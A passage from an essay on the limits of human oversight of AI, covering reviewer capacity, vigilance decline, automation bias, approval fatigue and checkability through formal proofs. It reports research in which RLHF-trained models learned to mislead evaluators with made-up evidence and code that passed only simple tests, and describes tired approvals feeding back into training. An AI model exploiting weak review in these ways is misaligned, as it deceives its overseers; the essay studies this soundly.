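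Suppose a team has ten people who each work 360 minutes a day. Writing a change takes 50 minutes and reviewing one takes 10. Each person can write six changes and review six, so the team produces 60 changes a day and checks all of them. If agents take over all the writing, the team has 3,600 minutes for review, which is enough for 360 changes, so output can grow sixfold before anything goes unchecked. More generally, if writing takes *w* minutes and review takes *v*, output can grow by a factor of (*w* + *v*)/*v*.

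The objection is therefore right about moderate growth, and reviewers may have more spare capacity than a simple count of pull requests suggests. But someone still has to tell the agents what to do. If that takes 10 minutes per change, the team can handle 180 changes, three times its original output. Changes may also get longer, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied, where they grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the team's changes grow that much and review time grows in proportion, it can handle about 131 changes, or 2.2 times its original output.

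Output per developer at that company rose 2.09 times. The times in this example are invented, so the close match means little. But the example suggests that the developers could perhaps have reviewed nearly everything if they had spent the time they saved on reviewing. The shortage of review there may have been partly a choice about how to use people's time. Elsewhere, Baolin and Harvey report in *Balancing AI tensions*, software engineers often use the time they save writing code to check it.

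Moving people to review raises the limit only once, however, while the number of agents can keep growing. At 20 times its original output, the team would face 1,200 changes a day. Even if everyone could spend the whole day reviewing, the team could check only 360 changes, or 30%. Each further doubling of output would halve that share.

The objector can reply that nobody has to produce 1,200 changes. A team that stops at 360 has six times its old output and has checked all of it, which is a very good result by most standards. But to stop there, the team has to leave its agents idle for much of the day while competitors may be running theirs.

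## How attention, trust and skill decline in people who oversee reliable machines

The reviewer in the previous section's examples catches 70% of faults throughout the day. Real people probably can't keep that up, and a reliable machine makes it harder because they rarely find a fault. Their attention can lapse within an hour of watching for something rare, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Even when alert, they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Over months or years, people who no longer do a task themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge it or take it over. The distinction between these problems matters because rest can restore attention but not a lost skill.

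### Watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search a screen for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this using a clock with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours. Mackworth published his results in 1948.

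People caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, with little further decline. The jumps were no harder to see later, so the decline must have come from the watchers. Mackworth also found that people kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

The drop from 85% to 75% in Mackworth's experiment was modest. It could be larger in people who oversee a good machine, because serious faults are rarer than Mackworth's signals, which were one movement in 150. But someone reading code has more to think about than someone watching a pointer, and can usually set their own pace, which may help them stay attentive. Mackworth's result shows that attention to rare events declines quickly, but it doesn't establish how large the decline is in people who oversee AI.

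Even an alert reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, and a reviewer flags 90% of faulty actions and 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 90 of these 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. To be right half the time, the reviewer would have to flag no more than about one sound action in 1,100.

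A reviewer who is wrong 98% of the time when they object has a good reason to object less. Suppose they become more reluctant and flag 0.5% of sound actions and 60% of faulty ones. About 11% of their alarms are now real, and they raise far fewer false ones, but they miss 40 of every 100 faults instead of 10. A falling detection rate can therefore reflect a fairly sensible response to frequent false alarms, as well as a lapse of attention.

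In Anthropic's test, testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the company doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at random, and the testers who got through the most requests may have been the ones who read least. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure, because testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, before they had much time to get tired.

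### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error: they overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in aviation and similar settings found both. The report also cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI system less often when doing so takes effort.

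In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited American participants online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". Participants had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Half the participants could simply mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to correct it.

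The participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their judgements were slightly more accurate overall, with 68% correct compared with 66% for the other participants, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The extra effort did discourage people from objecting, as the safety report says, but it didn't make their judgements less accurate overall.

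The experiment also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether participants could win a bonus for accuracy. Neither made a meaningful difference. Three correct suggestions are very few compared with months of reliable service, so they may not have been enough to make people trust the system. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, which may have been too little to matter.

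Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. This is only a correlation, and the researchers had survey answers from 1,230 of the participants. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit, but 31% of those that they could recognise as wrong only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion labeled as AI. No group worked alone or saw the same suggestions from a colleague, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from trusting a machine and how many came from the tables being difficult.

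Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in people who care about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

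People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves and then received advice, which sometimes contradicted them. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they overlook what a system fails to flag. The order probably matters too, because people who have already committed to an answer have something to defend, but a programmer who reads an agent's request usually has no answer of their own yet.

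### Losing the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants whose designers had automated whatever they could. The designers considered human operators unreliable, yet left them all the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operators mostly had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at monitoring a plant and at taking control of it. People can't watch attentively for long when very little happens, as Mackworth had shown. Taking control requires practised skills, and people who only watch get no practice. It also requires knowing what state the plant is in. An operator who has been running it by hand already knows this, but one who has been watching has to work it out while the trouble continues. Because operators have to take over mainly when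 something unusual has happened, they need more skill than they did before automation, but lack of practice has left them with less.

She also noticed that an automated plant can rely for a while on its operators' old skills. The first people to watch it had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. The systems that fail least may therefore need the most spending on training, which conflicts with the owner's aim of saving on labour. The same could happen in software, where the people now reviewing agents' code mostly learned by writing their own.

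This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in people who work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested it, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After that, whether the tool was on depended on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and his colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

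That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study's main weakness is that it compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor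 of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI switched on. In earlier randomised trials, such tools had raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so we would expect a rate nearer 36% if the doctors had otherwise been working as well as before. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could explain this, but so could haste. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

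A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors, the inexperienced doctors' final share was not significantly different from their first.

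The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be more a bad habit than a lost skill, and people can presumably break a habit faster than they can regain a skill. It would still matter for oversight, because someone overseeing a working AI system, like the Polish doctors, always has the machine nearby.

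### Approving what an agent does

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper collects other people's results and doesn't report new measurements.

They argue that the user of an agent has two roles. Someone who monitors a plant is employed to do that, but a programmer using a coding agent wants a finished program and is also supposed to stop the agent from doing harm. Each careful check delays the program. This leads, they write, to "approval fatigue", the inattentive clicking that Anthropic noticed among Claude Code's users.

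The slogan combines two claims. The first is that people get worse at checking during a long session, which fits Mackworth's experiment and, with the reservations above, Anthropic's. The second is that they lose the underlying skill over months, and the evidence for this is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish study, self-reports by programmers, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But the Polish doctors were doing a task with help, not supervising an agent, and writing an essay is different from both. It would be more accurate to say that relying on AI may degrade the overseer.

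Most published data on approvals come from Anthropic. When it introduced automated checks, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests; the later figure was 97%. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow practically anything. At some point, 62% had either switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type.

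These figures count only the requests that people still see, so they understate how much goes unread. But they may also overstate the problem, because a user who lets the agent run and watches what it does hasn't necessarily stopped overseeing it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another study by Anthropic, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

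This interpretation is reasonable, and if it's right, people are adapting to agents better than the approval rates suggest. But the figures don't show that the interruptions are well timed. Users may interrupt because the agent misunderstood them or because they changed their mind, and experienced users may also give their agents harder jobs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the difference in the same study as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns run without interruption. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem before the agent has done something irreversible, whereas approval at least gives the user a chance to decide before the agent acts.

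### When tired approval becomes training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could change the machine. Developers train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve or reject the agents' actions. A tired overseer tends to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training favours such plans, even if nobody intends it. These plans are harder to examine critically, so overseers approve them even more readily.

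In Anthropic's data, the testers approved about 95% of the clearly dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, while ordinary users approve 97% of all requests. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different. But if people approve dangerous commands nearly as often as average ones, a developer who trained on approvals would learn almost nothing from them about danger.

It is not known whether the loop operates in practice. Mitchell and her colleagues call it a potential loop and do not measure it. Developers can weaken it by using other signals, such as whether a user later undid the work, or by carefully checking a sample of approvals before training on them. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend such checks. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they regard as a further loss of human correction. But this also means that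 tired people have less influence on what the models learn.

### Restoring the overseer's judgement

Mitchell and her colleagues are critical of how people oversee agents now, but they think better design can improve it. Their remedies address different parts of the problem:

- To counter automation bias, overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- To reduce the number of requests, developers define what an agent may do without asking, and let people review a finished batch of related actions together.
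- To protect attention, organisations enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between jobs.
- To preserve skill, people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- To deal with the double role, someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output decides whether to approve it.

They would also track whether people spend less time on each review or object less often as the day goes on. They admit that this amounts to surveillance of workers, and that people may start changing how they work to score well on these measures.

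Mackworth's rest periods are good evidence that breaks help, at least for simple watching. But people who rest half the time check half as much, unless their employer hires more of them. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more effort than accepting. Designers who deliberately add effort to a review should therefore add it to approval, or to both choices equally. Most approval screens make refusal harder, since one click lets the agent continue, while a refusal leaves the user with an unfinished job.

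Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI, but the evidence on this is less encouraging. The Polish clinics were doing almost exactly that, because the date determined whether the tool was on, and detection on the days without it still fell. The heavier workload may explain the drop, in which case the study isn't evidence about rotation. But if the study is evidence that AI erodes skill, it is also some evidence that unaided days don't prevent this, at least within three months.

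### Deferring to the machine in advance

In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, the Syracuse University philosopher Himmelreich (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from people's weaknesses. He argues that people who use AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and therefore ignore the advice just when it would help them most. People who know that they misjudge difficulty should, he argues, commit themselves in advance to follow the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens' song. If they don't, others may make that commitment for them. A hospital, for instance, might stop its doctors from overruling a diagnostic system. He restricts the conclusion to some situations.

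People can accept a wrong answer that looks fine and also overrule a right one that looks odd, so this need not contradict the research on automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That gives Himmelreich some support, though it doesn't show that people reject good advice mainly in hard cases.

Simple arithmetic shows when he would be right. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in a share *a* of cases. An overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrules a share *o* of its right ones. The overseer improves the results only if

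(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *o*.

Suppose an overseer corrects half of a system's wrong answers and overrules 5% of its right ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, the overseer fixes 100 errors and introduces 40 in every 1,000 cases. If the system improves to 99% and the overseer performs just as well as before, they fix five errors and introduce about 50, so the system would do better without them.

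The experiment by Beck and colleagues is the opposite case. The supposed AI was wrong about four of the seven tables that counted towards the results. Someone who always deferred to it would have scored 43%, and someone who always rejected its answers would have scored 57%. The participants scored about 67%. Because the researchers chose the number of errors, the result doesn't show that people should generally overrule AI systems, but it does show that people who always defer to a system will be right only as often as the system is.

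The formula also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong for agents. A user who refuses a safe command loses a minute or two, but one who approves a dangerous command may lose a database. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless objection, the overseer of the 99% system prevents ten times as much harm as they cause, and it makes sense to keep them. Himmelreich's argument is strongest for decisions such as diagnoses, where overruling good advice can do as much damage as following bad advice.

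Odysseus committed in advance knowing what the Sirens would do. Someone who commits to following an AI system similarly needs to know that it will be more reliable than they are, including in unusual cases. They may know this about a well-tested diagnostic tool, but hardly anyone can know it about a new agent whose serious failures are rare. If the agent turns out to be misaligned, the commitment has removed a check that might have caught the problem.

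A trial could do much to settle the disagreement. Researchers would randomly assign real overseers to three groups. The first would approve actions as usual, the second would have the breaks, separate roles and unaided practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and in the third the AI system or an automated check would decide alone. The researchers would plant errors of varying difficulty, count wrong objections as well as missed errors, and run the trial for months, because loss of skill takes time to appear. They would also ask people to rate how hard each case was before seeing the AI's answer. If those ratings bore little relation to people's mistakes even after training, and the second group still did worse than the third, the results would support Himmelreich's position. If the second group kept catching errors that the machine missed, without raising too many false alarms, they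 would support the case for better design.

In Anthropic's test, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of those 116, or about 5%, so they added almost no protection as a second check. But they had only ordinary approval screens to work with. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for rested, trained reviewers whose only job is to review.

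## Judging work that the reviewer could not have done

Even a rested, alert and unhurried reviewer may face work they couldn't have produced, but they can sometimes still judge it. A patient who couldn't perform a hip operation can tell whether the hip still hurts, and an editor can spot a hole in the plot of a novel they couldn't have written. For work like this, premise 2 depends on how people can check the result as well as on how capable the machine is.

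### Why checking is often easier than producing

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, takes 169 attempts, but confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes a single multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. Nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factorise the largest numbers used in cryptography, but a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly. Solving a sudoku may also involve many false starts, but checking a finished grid only means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

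In these cases, the reviewer doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer or have any trust in the solver.

A small change to the question can remove this advantage. It's easy to confirm that a delivery route visits every town on a list, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists, because that means ruling out all the other routes. Overseers often have to ask the harder kind of question. A programmer can prove that a program has a fault by finding one input that makes it fail. To prove that it has no faults, they would have to show that it works on every input, and no general method can do this for all programs, as the next section explains.

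Other work has no clear test. A five-year plan to reorganise a hospital may have hundreds of steps that each look sensible, but its success depends on how staff and patients react. In open-ended research, people may disagree about whether the question was worth asking. Some code works until the database grows to ten times its present size. Pension advice may take decades to prove good or bad.

A reviewer can judge work by running a mechanical check, by following the reasoning, or by waiting to see what happens. The evidence on each method is quite different.

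### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

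If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, however long or strange the proof is. Mathematicians can know the statement is true without following the argument.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. Suppose someone writes a theorem about all numbers with a certain property, but a slip in the definition means that no number has it. Lean will accept a proof of the theorem, which is true but worthless. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this usually takes much less work than checking a proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

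A month earlier, the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Still, anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

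Readers have to follow the reasoning for the 58% of main results without a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

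The quick withdrawals suggest that people can still find mistakes in at least some of this work, but we don't know how many they have missed. Infobae also cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. In late October, OpenAI announced another result, on the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as saying that, before releasing the proof, it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

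### Answers that convince people and are wrong

When a reviewer relies on the reasoning, a persuasive mistake is more dangerous than an obvious one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models, may produce such mistakes. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss some kind of error, the training does little to discourage it.

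Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the model's choice and its argument. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers because people without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of about 34 tests each.

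Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
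| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier.

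The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on. Their reasons for choosing this reward were that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests too, and that it agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often. Better feedback is therefore at least a partial remedy when somebody can supply it.

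The evaluators also had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people a quarter of an hour. People with more time had already settled the right answers, so the reading task measured how well reviewers judge when hurried. That is closer to a shortage of review capacity than to work beyond human ability.

Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures is better evidence about reviewers' lack of understanding, because participants missed most of the errors that they could recognise only if they knew the accounting rules. But nobody had trained a system to make those errors convincing.

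### Persuading people and deceiving reviewers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

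The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research on them beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on another topic, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on another topic, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence and one with AI by about 21 pence.

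The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes and would leave roughly 23 seconds to consider each claim. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

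Persuasion is different from deceiving a reviewer. A persuader can succeed with true claims, on a question that has no right answer, while being open about what they want. Deceiving a reviewer means giving them a false belief about a particular piece of work, which the reviewer may be able to disprove by running the program or looking up the source. The participants only had to talk and then state an opinion. A reviewer whose job is to find errors would probably be harder to persuade.

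One finding does apply to review, however. The participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt that the other side had lied or made things up. A reviewer who relies on a system's own account of its work could have the same trouble, and so could a human judging a debate between AI systems. Limiting how much a system can write in its own defence might help.

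Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about politics but less so about review, because a reviewer approves an action based on what they believe at the time.

### When people can only see the outcome

Sometimes a reviewer can neither run a check nor follow the reasoning, and has to judge a system by its results. This works well when results come quickly and often. A spam filter makes hundreds of decisions a week, so its user soon knows whether it works well.

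Suppose instead that an AI adviser makes ten recommendations a year and each takes five years to prove right or wrong. After ten years, its users know the results of 50 recommendations. If all 50 turned out well, and the cases were similar and independent, the users could be 95% confident that the adviser fails less than about 6% of the time. For grave decisions, 6% may be far too high. The users would probably have replaced the adviser several times by then, and an old version's record is only weak evidence of how a new one will perform. They would also never find out what would have happened if they had ignored the advice.

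People can shorten the wait by looking at early signs, such as the first year's figures after a reform. But if they choose or train advisers by those signs, they may get advisers who are good at producing encouraging first-year figures, much as Wen and colleagues got programs that passed simple tests. People can also test a system on old decisions whose results they know, as long as the system hasn't already read about those results.

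### When evaluators run out of tests

Evaluators can avoid the wait by setting long tasks that they already know how to score. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, does this for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for a task that an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unattended.

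METR measures the length of most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

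In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail often in order to find the 50% point. In January, METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in its set, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. If an agent succeeds on most of those 31, the curve falls to 50% beyond most of the data.

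Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. If its odds of success keep falling by the same factor with each doubling of length, its horizon is about 38 hours. The horizon would be about 23 hours if the success rate at 16 hours were 55%, and about 86 hours if it were 65%. Among 31 tasks, a difference of five percentage points is one or two tasks. This example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because METR's curve uses all the tasks, but the task lengths are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

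METR can make longer tasks, but this gets expensive. Each attempt at a 160-hour task takes an expert a month of full-time work, and some attempts fail. Tests therefore become harder to build as systems improve, even if someone can score them in seconds.

This result supports premise 2 less strongly than its proponents might want. METR scores its tasks automatically, so a 30-hour task need not be harder to mark than a one-hour task. METR has too few long tasks, which is different from being unable to judge the work. METR also says that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, so human judges still notice faults that the tests miss. But METR doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks. Overseers worried about rare failures would find that figure more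 useful than the 50% horizon.

### Doubts that machines will exceed people

Some critics reject premise 2 because they don't expect machines to match human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the strongest claim of this kind in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence arises from the brain and body in their surroundings, a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce. Because computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will have general intelligence like ours. They accept that machines can beat people at narrow, well-defined tasks.

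A common reply is that engineers may not need to model the brain to build something that does the same work, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Landgrebe and Smith's claim would then apply to only one way of building intelligent machines, and other ways might succeed.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026. His view and the 722 manuscripts are strong evidence against the claim that original mathematics was out of reach for machines. They are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, who can reply that mathematics is among the most well-defined kinds of work. The model also produced results for only 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, though no human mathematician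 could have attempted that range.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts language models in particular. He has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a working model of the physical world, plan poorly, and accumulate errors as they write. If each step of an argument had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a 500-step argument would be right less than 1% of the time. The Lean proofs are evidence against his claim about errors, because they suggest that such systems can avoid or repair them. This assumes that OpenAI's unreleased model is still basically a language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a similar surprise in July 2025, when a language model reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems a few weeks after the mathematician Terence Tao had called them too hard for AI to solve in real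 time.

The evidence on physical and visual work supports LeCun more. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and estimated one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Newer models have probably improved at such work, but a proof in Lean doesn't show whether they have. LeCun also expects other designs to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so his doubts bear mainly on when premise 2 might come true for most kinds of work, and with which systems.

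Even if these critics are right about intelligence, premise 2 could still be true. Agents that are less able than a good programmer already write more code than their reviewers read. A system far more capable than its overseers can also be easy to check, as long as it delivers factorisations or Lean proofs. Whether machines will surpass people matters most for Yampolskiy's version of the argument, which assumes superintelligence.

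The mathematics results offer a different and perhaps better reason to doubt premise 2, because they show that checking can improve along with the systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described research-level proofs whose correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". In August, according to noze, the company published ten results that each came with a Lean proof, and by October it had such proofs for about 150. If AI makes formal proofs and tests easy to write, people may be able to check much more of what it produces. That would help a lot with mathematics and cryptographic software, but less with the five-year plan for the hospital, since nobody knows how to write down what a correct plan would be.

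## What formal results say about the limits of oversight

The measurements in the last four sections could change with better tools or training. Some writers make a stronger claim, that mathematics shows oversight must fail once a system is complex or capable enough. They rely mainly on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which describes how many different responses a regulator needs, and on the undecidability of the halting problem, which limits what anyone can predict about computer programs. Both results are correct, but neither shows that people can't oversee AI systems.

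### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1956 he described regulation as a game for two players. One player, representing disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the outcomes from varying. A thermostat, a pilot or a person overseeing an AI agent could be the regulator.

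The table below has eight disturbances and two responses, and the letters stand for outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q |
| 2 | q | p |
| 3 | r | s |
| 4 | s | r |
| 5 | t | u |
| 6 | u | t |
| 7 | v | w |
| 8 | w | v |

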